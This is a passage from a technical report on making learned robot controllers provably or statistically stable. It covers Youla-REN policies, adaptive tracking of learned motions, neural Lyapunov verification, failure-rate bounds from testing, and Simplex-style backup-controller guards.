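They prefer this to stability around one equilibrium because a learned controller has to work over many operating conditions, including some absent from its training data. They also require the closed loop to be Lipschitz, so that a small change in its inputs causes only a proportionally small change in its behaviour.

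The Youla-REN uses a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) for $Q$. A REN is a network with memory whose equations make it contracting for every setting of its parameters. Training can therefore change the parameters freely, and the Youla-REN remains stable at every stage of training, whatever the reward.

This guarantee depends on assumptions that the designer has to justify. The base controller must make the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz, and the observer must have both properties too. The observer must also reproduce the robot's state exactly when it starts from the correct state and there are no disturbances. Finally, the equations must be sufficiently smooth.

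Barbara and colleagues prove that, if the robot is linear or measures its whole state, the class contains exactly the controllers that give a contracting and Lipschitz closed loop. The result can fail for a nonlinear robot with partial measurements and unknown disturbances. In their counterexample, a one-dimensional system containing the term $0.5|x|$, every component meets its assumption, yet two runs under the same constant disturbance never converge. The absolute value makes the prediction error depend on the correction, which again creates a feedback loop.

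The counterexample stays bounded, and Barbara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let $E_t$ be the size of the observer's error at step $t$, and $D$ the largest combined disturbance and sensor noise so far. Then

$$E_t \le a\,\rho^t E_0 + b\,D$$

where $a$, $b$ and $\rho < 1$ depend only on the observer. The learned correction does not appear in the bound, so it cannot drive the prediction error beyond what the disturbances allow. The robot stays in a tube around its undisturbed trajectory, and the tube's radius grows with the disturbance. This resembles input-to-state stability. Barbara and colleagues advise designers to measure or estimate as many disturbances as they can and feed them to the observer, because only the unknown part widens the tube.

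Barbara and colleagues tested the Youla-REN in three simulations. In one, the training objective penalised only motor effort, so the policy with the lowest penalty was to do nothing and let the system become unstable. The Youla-REN's penalty was well below the base controller's, and it stayed stable. Another simulation used a textbook problem in which the optimal controller lies very close to unstable ones. For comparison, they trained residual policies, which also add a network's output to the base controller but give the network the raw measurements. Some of these looked stable for the length of a training run but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN came close to the optimal score and remained stable.

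The remaining simulation is the most relevant to robots, because the designer's model was wrong. A cart balanced a pole whose mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, but the model assumed 0.2 kg. Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain theorem to calculate a limit on $Q$'s gain, as in the example with the factor 1.24. The Youla-REN was stable over the whole range. A residual policy with a standard recurrent network became unstable for light poles. Giving the residual policy its own small-gain limit made it stable, but it performed far worse, because the limit has to be much tighter for a policy that acts on raw measurements.

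The Youla-REN performed worse than an optimal controller that knew the mass and could vary its gains over time, but about as well as one with fixed gains. Some unrestricted networks performed similarly on short runs after much longer training. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might also make such networks stable. Their own method would guarantee stability without such tuning, but it requires the observer.

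### Wrapping a learned motion in a tracking controller

Many robot arms learn a motion instead of a controller. A person guides the robot's hand through a task a few times, and a network learns a velocity field $f_\theta$, which gives the desired velocity at each hand position. The manufacturer's controller, which users often cannot access, then moves the joints.

A designer can restrict the velocity field. SEDS, a method from 2011, permits only fields in which every path ends at the target. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, note that such strict constraints often make the robot reproduce the demonstrated motion less accurately. Their design, $\mathcal{L}_1$-DS, leaves the field unrestricted and gets its guarantee from a tracking controller around it.

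The controller follows the learned field from a starting point to obtain a reference path $z^*(t)$. It then finds the smallest velocity correction $u_{\text{nom}}$ that makes a Lyapunov function of the tracking error $e = z - z^*$ shrink at a chosen rate. A predictor compares the hand's actual movement with the expected one and attributes the difference to a disturbance $\sigma$. An adaptive term $u_a$ subtracts the estimated disturbance, after a filter has removed fast fluctuations that could destabilise the arm:

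$$\dot z = f_\theta(z) + u_{\text{nom}} + u_a + \sigma(z)$$

Like $Q$, the adaptive term reacts to prediction errors, but the designer fixes the reaction in advance. In the one-line robot, it corresponds roughly to $q = -1$, which cancels a steady push.

If the Lyapunov function lies between $\alpha_1\|e\|^2$ and $\alpha_2\|e\|^2$, the hand stays within a distance

$$\rho = \|e(t_0)\|\sqrt{\alpha_2/\alpha_1} + \varepsilon$$

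of the reference path. The designer can choose any $\varepsilon > 0$, but a small one requires a fast filter and a short sampling time.

To use $\mathcal{L}_1$-DS, the designer needs no model of the arm's motors, but does need a bound on the size of $\sigma$ and another on how quickly it changes with the hand's position. If the arm picks up a tool that pushes $\sigma$ past its bound, the calculated sampling time may be too long and the hand may leave the tube. The theorem also treats $\sigma$ as a function of position alone, but an arm that lags behind its commands makes different errors at different speeds.

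Pathak and colleagues tested the design in simulated two-dimensional handwriting. They scored each run by the distance between the executed path and the reference, as a fraction of the distance without any tracking controller. With a sudden disturbance on ten non-repeating shapes, the stabilising correction alone scored 0.63, and adding the adaptive term reduced this to 0.12. The smallest improvement was on repeating shapes with a fluctuating disturbance, from 0.65 to 0.54. The tests included sudden pulses and a simulated arm that lagged, neither of which fits the theorem's assumption about $\sigma$, so the results are evidence that the design is robust but don't confirm the bound. Pathak and colleagues leave tests on physical arms to future work.

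The tracking controller keeps the hand near the learned path, even if that path goes through a table. It also needs a rule for what to do after a push has delayed the hand. Pathak and colleagues match the hand's recent movement to a section of the reference and resume from there, so the hand completes the shape late instead of cutting a corner to catch up. The theorem, however, is about how far the hand is from its scheduled position at each moment. Another drawback is that the adaptive term resists every steady force, including that of a person trying to push the arm away.

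### A learned map for a hopping robot

A tracking controller can directly control only the parts of a robot's state that the motors can change. ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot, has flywheels that turn its body in flight but can't change its path through the air, so it steers by choosing the angle at which it lands. The doctoral thesis *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) divides the robot's state into an actuated part $\eta$, which contains the body's orientation and rotation, and an unactuated part $z$, which contains its position and velocity. A network learns a map $\psi$, called a *zero dynamics policy*, from $z$ to the $\eta$ that the robot should have at landing.

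A small example shows why this can stabilise the whole robot. Let $z_k$ be the distance from the target at hop $k$ and $\eta_k$ the landing angle, with $z_{k+1} = 1.2z_k + \eta_k$. If the robot lands at exactly the prescribed angle, $\psi(z_k) = -0.7z_k$, the distance halves at every hop. If the angle is off by $e_k$, then $z_{k+1} = 0.5z_k + e_k$. A tracking controller that drives $e_k$ to zero therefore drives the distance to zero too.

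Jimenez Rodriguez proves the general result under two conditions. A robot that lands as the map prescribes must be able to do so again at the next landing, and $z$ must converge exponentially as long as it does. Any controller that drives $e = \eta - \psi(z)$ to zero exponentially then stabilises the whole robot. The proof adds a Lyapunov function for $e$ to one for $z$. In the continuous-time version, the sum $V = \sigma V_e + V_z$, where $\sigma$ is now a weight, satisfies

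$$\dot V \le -\sigma k_e\|e\|^2 - k_z\|z\|^2 + c\,\|e\|\,\|z\|$$

The last term represents how much an error in the angle disturbs the position. If $\sigma$ is larger than $c^2/(4k_ek_z)$, the other two terms outweigh it and $V$ always decreases.

For a hopping robot, the designer also has to know how landing affects the error in $\eta$. An impact can magnify this error by up to a factor of $L_\Delta$, and the tracking controller has only the flight time, which is at least $T^*$, to reduce it again. The proof requires the controller to converge fast enough that the error still shrinks from one landing to the next. A harder floor or a shorter hop can violate this condition even if the network doesn't change.

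To train the map, Jimenez Rodriguez samples values of $z$, uses a numerical optimiser to find the best next hop, and measures how far the robot ends up from the angle given by the map. If this loss is zero everywhere, the optimal hops keep the robot on the map, and the theorem applies. Training on samples makes the loss small but not zero everywhere, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the trained network.

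The real robot, ARCHER, also uses a different controller from the one in the proof. The proof's controller predicts the next landing and follows a planned trajectory towards it, while ARCHER uses a PD controller because it worked well enough in practice. The training assumes that this PD controller reaches each angle perfectly and that the angle has almost no effect on when the robot lands.

Despite these gaps, ARCHER made more than 3,000 stable hops. It hopped on a treadmill, climbed stairs, went down a 20-degree ramp and crossed a narrow plank. The learned map agrees with a standard linear controller near the target and departs from it further away, where the motors' limits matter. The hops are stronger evidence than a simulation can give, but the count includes only stable hops, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The robot also got its position from external motion-capture cameras, which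 it wouldn't have outside a laboratory.

The method is also demanding to train. A step with 30 samples takes about two seconds, and the optimiser must start from a controller that already stabilises the robot. Jimenez Rodriguez used an older hand-written rule for placing the foot to start the optimiser and to pretrain the network.

### Does the restriction exclude good policies?

These designs restrict the robot to a permitted class of policies, which may exclude the best one. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for linear systems and for nonlinear ones with full measurements, the class includes every controller that achieves a contracting and Lipschitz closed loop. Jimenez Rodriguez gives a more limited answer to the concern, which is that near an equilibrium, a stabilising map exists for every locally controllable system, roughly meaning one whose motors can steer it to any nearby state.

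These replies don't settle the matter, because requiring contraction restricts which policies the robot can learn. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right, whichever is closer. Two copies of the robot that start on opposite sides of the dividing line move apart, so the policy is not contracting, although it may be the best one. The designer can get around this by letting a planner choose the side and treating the choice as a known input, but the planner's choice then needs its own analysis.

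The objection about models is harder to answer. When a foot or finger touches something, its velocity changes almost instantly. One of two nearly identical movements may touch the object while the other misses it, so an observer that is slightly wrong about the distance will predict the wrong outcome. The prediction error is then large even without a disturbance. Barbara and colleagues accept the need for a good observer, and implicitly a good model, as a drawback of their method. They leave observers for complex real systems to future work, and none of their simulations involves contact.

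This approach can work for robots that make and break contact, as ARCHER does. Jimenez Rodriguez includes the whole impact in a model that describes the robot from one landing to the next. This works because ARCHER has one foot, which lands once per hop at a fairly predictable time. A hand turning a screwdriver makes and breaks several contacts in no fixed order, and the thesis and the other two works offer no evidence for such a task. A designer could still use a Youla controller for the arm that carries the hand, but its guarantee would not cover the grip.

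### What an assessor should ask for

If a supplier claims that a controller is stable whatever it learns, that claim covers every possible setting of the learned part. An assessor can therefore test it in ways that wouldn't work for an ordinary policy.

- Ask which theorem applies and whether the robot satisfies it. The full contraction result does not cover a nonlinear robot with partial measurements and unknown disturbances unless the supplier also shows that a suitable gain limit holds. Otherwise the supplier can claim only the tube.
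- Ask for the region in which the guarantee holds. The one-line robot's motor can apply a correction of at most 1, so on the same equations a lean above 5 would grow whatever the controller did. No base controller can be stable for every starting state of such a robot.
- Switch off the learned part and test the base controller at the lightest and heaviest permitted loads. Barbara and colleagues designed theirs to be stable for every pole mass in the range before they trained anything.
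- Measure how much the learned correction affects the prediction error. The integrator can add a known test signal to the correction and record the change. The largest measured ratio, multiplied by the limit on $Q$'s gain, must be below one with some margin, since a test signal may miss the worst case.
- Load random parameters into a Youla-REN and run it in simulation for several times the length of a training run. It may perform badly, but it must remain stable. A single unstable run shows that an assumption or the code is wrong.
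- For a zero dynamics policy, ask for the largest deviation from the map over the whole region, since the training loss is only an average. If each hop adds a deviation of at most $d$ and the tracking controller multiplies the old error by $\alpha < 1$, the error settles within $d/(1-\alpha)$. The supplier then has to show that the robot can tolerate an error of that size.
- Find out what retraining invalidates. A retrained REN needs no new stability proof if the base controller, the observer and the gain limit stay the same. A retrained zero dynamics policy is a new map, and its deviations have to be measured again.
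- Ask for a list of all the differences between the controller in the proof and the one on the robot. For ARCHER, that list would include the PD controller, and the supplier would need measurements showing that it reduces the error quickly enough between landings.

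## Proving or testing that a learned policy is stable

A Youla controller is stable whatever its network learns, but many walking policies and many arm policies trained on human demonstrations are ordinary networks without that structure. A guarantee for such a policy has to be about one set of trained parameters. The team can try to prove that these parameters give a stable closed loop, which requires a model of the robot and so far works only for systems with few states. Otherwise, the team can test the robot and calculate how often it might still fail.

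### Training a policy together with its proof

A proof needs a Lyapunov function $V$ that decreases at every step. Engineers can rarely write one down for a controller that contains a neural network, so they train a second network to serve as $V$. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a rough policy, such as a network that copies a linear controller, and a first candidate for $V$.
2. Search for states where $V$ fails to decrease. A common method starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse.
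3. Add these states to the training set and adjust both networks.
4. Repeat the search and the training until the search finds nothing.
5. Run a verifier, a program that checks every state in a region instead of a sample. If the check fails, return to training.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train both networks to reduce the penalty

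$$\max\{0,\; V(f(x,\pi(x))) - V(x) + \delta\}$$

where $f(x,\pi(x))$ is the next state and $\delta$ is the desired decrease. They build $V$ so that it is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else for any parameters, which leaves only the decrease to check. The policy has no such structure. They found that training often fails from a random start, so the policy first learns to imitate a linear controller.

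Suppose the one-line robot's policy outputs $u = -0.7x$ except for backward leans between 0.3 and 0.4, where it outputs zero. With $V = |x|$, the search can find a violation at a backward lean of 0.35, which grows to 0.42. At the next step the lean halves to 0.21, and the robot goes on to straighten up. A violation therefore means that the proof has failed, but the robot may still be stable. Training can remove the violation by making the policy act in the gap, or by changing $V$ so that it is higher at 0.35 than at 0.42.

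An early version of the loop appeared in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), which used a solver called dReal as the verifier. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier paper's convergence guarantee is unsound because the learned policy is not guaranteed to output the right command at the equilibrium. If the one-line robot's policy added a constant 0.01 to its command, the robot would come to rest at a lean of 0.02 instead of upright. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the network's output at the equilibrium from its output at every state, then adding the correct command for the equilibrium.

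They also changed how training chooses its states. Their $V$ approximates a function from a theorem by Vladimir Zubov:

$$W(x) = \tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty \|\phi(t,x)\|^p\,dt\Big)$$

Here $\phi(t,x)$ is the robot's deviation from the equilibrium at time $t$ after starting at $x$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral adds up all future deviations. It is finite if the robot returns quickly enough and infinite if it never returns, in which case $W$ equals 1. $W$ therefore marks the edge of the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the robot returns to the equilibrium. Training uses states on both sides of the current estimate of this edge. Random sampling would rarely pick states inside the region, because the final region for a cart balancing a pole took up less than 1 per cent of the training domain.

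### Checking a whole region

Testing sampled trajectories can't replace formal verification. When Li and colleagues left out the search for violations, every sampled trajectory of the cart and pole still converged, but none of the trained controllers passed formal verification.

A simple verifier checks how much $V$ decreases at each point of a grid and uses a bound on how much that decrease can change between points. Take the one-line robot with $u = -0.7x$, so that the lean halves at each step and $V = |x|$ decreases by $0.5|x|$. Moving the starting lean by a small distance changes $V$ by at most that distance now and by at most half of it at the next step, so the decrease changes by at most 1.5 times the distance. If every lean is within 0.01 of a grid point, a point passes when the decrease there is more than 0.015, because $V$ must then decrease at every lean within 0.01 of that point.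 With 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, the check proves that $V$ decreases for all leans of size 0.04 or more in that range.

The grid check fails close to the upright equilibrium because the decrease in $V$ approaches zero there. A finer grid shrinks the region where the check fails but never eliminates it, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Li and colleagues leave one out because training does not guarantee that their $V$ is exactly zero at the equilibrium, which makes violations nearby unavoidable. Neither check therefore establishes asymptotic stability. Li and colleagues check only the states with $c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2$. If $V$ decreases at all of them and no trajectory can leave the region through the edge of the training domain, every trajectory that starts with $V \le c_2$ reaches $V \le c_1$ in finite time and stays there.

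A grid of this kind soon becomes too large, since 100 points for one state variable become 100 million for four. Practical verifiers use larger cells and calculate bounds on the networks' outputs over each cell. Ledesma Martin and Pauli treat the question as an optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each uncertain neuron is active. If the largest possible change in $V$ is negative, the cell passes. The calculation may overestimate that change, so a cell can fail without containing a real violation.

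Even when every cell passes, a robot can leave the checked region before it settles. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of $V$ just outside the region and certify only the states inside it that have a lower value. For a pendulum, they checked a square with an area of 576 (in units of angle times speed), but the certified area averaged only 132 with their best type of network. Checking successive rings around the square increased that average to 821 without retraining.

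### What the proofs cover so far

The table gives average region sizes over several training runs, in the states' own units, so they are not comparable between systems.

| System | States | What the check established | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 2 | $V$ decreases outside a small neighbourhood of upright | 821 | 259 s, including training |
| Vehicle following a circle, Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 2 | the same, around the path | 24 | 156 s, including training |
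| Pendulum with a strong motor, Li and colleagues | 2 | every trajectory reaches a small set and stays there | 2,947 | 3.6 s |
| Cart and pole, Li and colleagues | 4 | the same | 306 | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues | 6 | the state never leaves one set; convergence checked only by searching for violations | 6.6 million, by search only | 58 hours for the one set |
| Full quadrotor, Li and colleagues | 12 | over a million sampled trajectories converged; no proof | 1.2 billion, by sampling only | no formal check |

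Verification has become much faster for small systems. On the two-state problems, dReal took between 114 and 39,265 seconds, while the verifier that Li and colleagues extended took about 3 to 4. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that dReal ran for over an hour without finishing on two of four pendulum trials. The older solver, dReal, can still handle some slightly larger problems, such as the three-state system in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), where it confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a controller that keeps an iron ball levitating.

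The proofs soon weaken as systems get larger. The six-state result is only forward invariance, which means the quadrotor stays inside the set but could rock there forever. With twelve states, the search kept finding violations of the decrease condition, even though all the sampled trajectories converged. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where the verifier must bound a product of derivatives. Their comparison includes six-state regions from discrete-time methods that avoid this product, so four states is not necessarily the limit. A G1 has 58 states in its joints alone, and its feet also make and break contact.

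A neural $V$ does not always help. For the vehicle, an ordinary quadratic function certified an average area of 56, more than twice that of the best neural one. The pendulum is an easy test because its motor can supply about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. A humanoid's ankle has much less torque to spare.

These certificates apply to an exact model without pushes. To extend one to a real robot, the team needs to know how much $V$ decreases. For the one-line robot, $V$ falls by $0.5|x|$. A 0.04 error in the factor 1.2 reduces that by at most $0.04|x|$, and pushes reduce it by at most another 0.06. The lean therefore still shrinks whenever it is larger than $0.06/0.46$, or about 0.13. The integrator can't do this calculation if the supplier reports only that $V$ decreases.

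### Proving stability under random disturbances

If the disturbances are random, $V$ may increase after a push even though the robot is stable. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) requires $V$ to decrease only on average. Its certificate proves that, with probability one, the state eventually enters a target set and remains there.

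The certificate is a non-negative function $V$ that must meet two conditions. Wherever $V$ is at least $M$, its expected value must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ in the next step. Outside the target set, $V$ must be at least $M + L\Delta + \delta$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how sharply $V$ changes, $\Delta$ is the furthest the state can move in one step and $\delta$ is positive.

The proof has three steps:

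- **The state reaches the inner part of the target set, where $V \le M$.** Since $V$ cannot fall below zero, it can't keep losing $\varepsilon$ on average forever. Starting at $x_0$, the state gets there within $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average.
- **It may then never leave the target set.** One step out of the inner part raises $V$ to at most $M + L\Delta$. To leave the target set, $V$ would have to climb by another $\delta$ while its expected value was falling. The probability of this is at most

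$$p = \frac{M + L\Delta}{M + L\Delta + \delta} < 1$$

- **It can't keep leaving.** After each departure the state returns, and the same limit applies again. The probability of more than $N$ departures and returns is therefore at most $p^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

For example, if $M$, $L\Delta$ and $\delta$ are all 1, then $p$ is two thirds, and the probability of more than 20 departures and returns is at most about 1 in 3,300.

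Ansaripour and colleagues train the policy and $V$ in the same kind of loop, and can also search for a certificate for an existing policy. Their verifier works like the grid for the one-line robot, but checks the expected decrease in $V$. It certified a two-state linear system in 3,660 seconds and a pendulum in 2,619 seconds, including training. The computation grows linearly with the size of the policy network, but exponentially with the number of states. The pendulum's grid had a spacing of 0.003 and so needed at least 4 million points. The same spacing with four states would require at least 16 trillion points.

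"Stable with probability one" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The pendulum's target set covers 98 per cent of the permitted states, including angles of almost 180 degrees. Ansaripour and colleagues plot a smaller set in which the pendulum settles, and a buyer should ask how large that smaller set is. The guarantee also allows the state to leave the target set several times before staying in it. For a humanoid, this could mean several falls, and the proof would work only if the policy could also get the robot up again. Finally, the method assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent and have a known distribution, which is not the case when a person leans on the robot for two seconds.

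### Policies that copy demonstrations

A policy can perform well without a proof that it is stable. Many robot arms learn by imitation, in which a network learns to output the same actions as a human demonstrator. The demonstrator rarely makes large errors, so the training data contain few examples of how to correct them. For example, if a demonstrator always kept the one-line robot's lean below 0.1, the data would not determine what the policy does at 0.5.

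Some learned policies plan a *chunk* of several actions and carry it out before checking new measurements. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that long enough chunks can make the learned closed loop stable if the robot's own dynamics shrink small errors at a fixed rate. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured whether errors do shrink in twelve simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, inserting a tool and opening a drawer.

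Starting from a given state, Goyal ran the simulation once normally and once with a small error in the first action. The size of the error matched the policy's typical prediction error. In the open-loop test, the arm then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy planned again at every step, with the same random numbers in both runs so that only the added error could drive them apart. Goyal fitted the distance $d_j$ between the two runs after $j$ steps to

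$$\log d_j \approx \alpha + \lambda j$$

and averaged the rate $\lambda$ over repeated runs. A negative $\lambda$ means that the error shrinks. In the main setting, Goyal called a state stable if the fitted rate corresponded to at least a halving of the error over 24 steps, and unstable if it corresponded to at least a doubling. The rate also had to be large compared with its statistical uncertainty. All other states were unresolved.

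In the closed-loop test, where the policy replanned at each step, only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, while hundreds were unstable or unresolved. An unresolved state is not necessarily unstable. For states where the error grew in the open-loop test, replanning often stopped the error from clearly growing but rarely made it clearly shrink, so almost none of these states became stable.

The results depend on the length of the test. For demonstrations of lifting, 21 per cent of states were unstable in the open-loop test over 24 steps, but 70 per cent were over 8 steps. The two runs usually separate quickly and then stay about the same distance apart. The tests don't measure how often the tasks failed. An arm may still pick up the cube if it stays two millimetres from its original path instead of returning to it. The tests also don't cover the usual way of running these policies, in which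 the robot executes part of a chunk and then plans again.

Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that a policy is stable just because the human it copied was. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states and the actions that recover from them, but did not test whether this increases the number of stable states.

### Policies that learned from their own mistakes

Reinforcement learning exposes a policy to many such states. A simulated walker stumbles because of its own actions, and training rewards it for staying up. This gives the policy practice in recovering, which ordinary imitation does not, but it does not guarantee stability.

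Spot's record gives this explanation some support, because Boston Dynamics reports fewer falls with the partly learned controller than with the earlier one. The company's internal fleet runs 2,000 robot-hours a week, which is enough to measure the new fall rate. One fall every 500 hours, for instance, would mean about four falls a week. But the company has not published the rate, and because the learned policy is only part of the controller, Spot's record cannot show how stable a policy would be if it controlled every joint by itself.

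The evidence from walkers and arms also concerns different properties. Boston Dynamics counts falls, while Goyal measures whether small errors shrink. A robot that wanders from side to side without falling would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The comparison makes it plausible that practice in recovering matters, but a fair test would measure both on the same robot and task, with and without that practice.

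### How much a run without failures can show

Suppose a robot passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

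If a policy completes $n$ trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. A rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 such trials to support. Small experiments provide very little evidence of reliability. The G1 with the fine-tuned policy completed all ten of its trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and it takes around 4,700 trials to support the same rate of 1 in 1,000.

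For continuous operation, if the rate of falling is constant, the corresponding bound after $T$ hours without a fall is $3/T$ falls per hour. To support a claim of at most one fall per 10,000 hours, a team needs 30,000 hours without a fall. A fleet as large as Spot's could collect them in 15 weeks, but a single robot would need almost three and a half years.

Many large test counts are not counts of independent trials. ARCHER's 3,000 hops were not independent, because each hop began where the previous one ended. Similarly, 3,000 kicks on three floors provide plenty of evidence about kicks, but if a failure depends mainly on the floor, the sample size is closer to three.

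The bound also applies only to the conditions the team sampled. Suppose one push in a hundred happens on a wet floor, where the robot falls half the time. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 200, and 3,000 representative trials would produce about 15 falls. If all the trials take place on dry floors, the robot may pass every one. Simulated trials have the same limitation. Li and colleagues' million trajectories support a failure rate of at most about 3 in a million for starts sampled in the same way, but only in their simulator.

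Deliberately difficult trials are better than random ones for finding failures, but they do not give a failure rate. A team needs both kinds and should report them separately. It should also report earlier attempts, because if it retrains the policy after each failure and restarts the count, one of the new versions may eventually pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If retraining never improves that rate, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51 per cent.

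### Who owes the proof, the model and the test conditions

The policy's trainers should provide the certificate, because they can change the network if the check fails. They should hand over both networks, the model equations, the certified region, the excluded neighbourhood and the amount by which $V$ decreases. The integrator can then rerun the verifier without trusting the training process. An updated policy needs a new certificate.

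The robot's designer is usually best placed to supply the model and a bound on its error. The integrator has to confirm that the bound holds for the robot as built, including delays and sensor errors that the equations may omit. For example, Ledesma Martin and Pauli assume that the policy knows the exact state and that the state changes in steps of 0.05 seconds. If nobody takes responsibility for the model error, the certificate is evidence only about a simulation of the robot.

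When there is no proof, the operator should describe the floors, loads and pushes that the robot will meet. The integrator turns this description into ranges, and decides before testing what counts as a failure and how many trials to run. For the 3,000 trials, the resulting claim could read:

> Policy version 7 completed all 3,000 trials without a fall. For each trial, we drew the floor, load, starting posture and push independently from the attached distributions. With 95 per cent confidence, the robot falls in at most 1 in 1,000 trials under these conditions. We discarded no trials, and we attach the results of versions 1 to 6.

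This claim covers only falls. If the buyer also needs the robot to return to its intended motion, the team has to count a trial as a failure whenever the robot doesn't do so within a stated time.

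## Guards that switch to a backup controller

Tests can show that a policy rarely fails, but a robot that relies on the policy alone still falls when it does. A switching guard can prevent some of these falls by running alongside the policy and handing control to a backup controller while the backup can still keep the robot from falling. The policy then needs no proof, because the guarantee comes from the backup, the switching rule and the model on which that rule is based.

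### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Phan and colleagues adapted for their rover. It has an unverified advanced controller, a verified baseline controller and a decision module. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed Simplex, and engineers first used it to upgrade control software safely while a system was running.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is known to be correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks whether its output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the computer uses the slow program instead.

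Motor commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. However, the decision module can calculate where the command would take the robot. It rejects a command if the baseline controller might be unable to stabilise the robot afterwards, and accepts all others, including bad ones.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for many conditions. A secondary controller uses the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay in states that the secondary controller could handle.

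Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the advanced controller must not corrupt the baseline controller, the baseline controller must always run on time, and the baseline controller must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. On a robot, the first two properties can fail if the policy and its backup share a processor. A policy stuck in an endless loop could then stop the backup from running.

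The decision module must also switch while the robot is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it within its limits. Switching at the limit itself would be too late, as Foo points out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name.

For a linear model, engineers can find part of this set with a Lyapunov function of the form $V(x) = x^\top P x$. The states with $V(x) \le c$ form an ellipsoid, and engineers use optimisation to search for the largest one that fits inside the limits. If the backup takes over anywhere in this ellipsoid and keeps control, it provides both safety and asymptotic stability.

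Sha's group demonstrated this with a real inverted pendulum that people could control over the internet. Users could upload their own software, including software with deliberate bugs. Simplex detected when control was deteriorating and took over before the pendulum fell.

### The recoverable set of the one-line robot

Suppose the one-line robot falls over when its lean exceeds 5. The policy now sends its command $u$ directly to the motor, without the clamp or the designer's feedback. That feedback, $u = -0.7x$, is now the backup controller. The motor can deliver at most 1, so the backup brakes with full force whenever the lean exceeds 1.43.

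In the worst case, a push of 0.1 adds to the lean at every step. Under full braking, the next lean is then

$$1.2x - 1 + 0.1 = 1.2x - 0.9$$

This is no larger than $x$ if $x \le 4.5$, so the recoverable set contains all leans of size 4.5 or less. A lean of 4.6 is within the limit of 5, but under the worst pushes it grows despite full braking and passes 5 at the ninth step. At exactly 4.5, the backup can only hold the lean steady until the pushes weaken.

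The guard accepts a command if the worst possible next lean is still recoverable:

$$|1.2x + u| + 0.1 \le 4.5$$

At a lean of 4, the command $u = 0.2$ could increase the lean to 5.1, so the guard blocks it and runs the backup, which brings the lean to at most 3.9. The guard would accept $u = -0.5$, because the next lean would be at most 4.4. If the guard couldn't read the policy's command, it would have to allow for the worst one, +1, and take over at every lean above 2.83.

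The recoverable set is sensitive to errors in the model. If a heavier load raises the factor from 1.2 to 1.3, the set shrinks from 4.5 to 3. A guard that still uses 4.5 would allow a lean of 4, which grows to 4.2 under full braking even without a push. The stability claim for this robot allowed 0.06 for pushes and an error of only 0.04 in the factor, but the recoverable set then reaches only 3.92, because the effect of the error grows with the lean.

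*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this weakness. Physical damage can invalidate the set of states that Simplex treats as recoverable, so the design adds a monitor, much like the alarm on $\hat w$ in the responsibility table, that estimates how far the system's behaviour departs from the model. The design switches to the backup when this estimate exceeds a threshold, even if the state is well within the safe region. The backup is designed to tolerate changes in the dynamics, such as extra friction from damaged wheels on a cart that balances a pendulum.

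RSimplex requires a minimum time between failures and a known bound on how much each failure can change the dynamics. It also assumes that all sensors and motors keep working, so its guarantee doesn't cover a humanoid whose knee motor stops responding.

An engineer may also calculate a recoverable set that is smaller than the real one. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) explains that verification tools approximate the reachable states with simple shapes that are slightly too large. The errors add up, so the tool can prove safety only for a smaller set, and the guard intervenes more often than it needs to. The paper's guard enlarges the set while the system runs. When it blocks a command, it analyses the state that the command would have led to. If it can prove that the backup is safe from there, it adds that state and all states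 the backup would reach from it, and accepts such commands in future. Otherwise, it looks for a short series of commands that leads back into the known set.

Maderbacher and colleagues also observe that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule without showing how to get them. An assessor should check that a supplier hasn't done the same.

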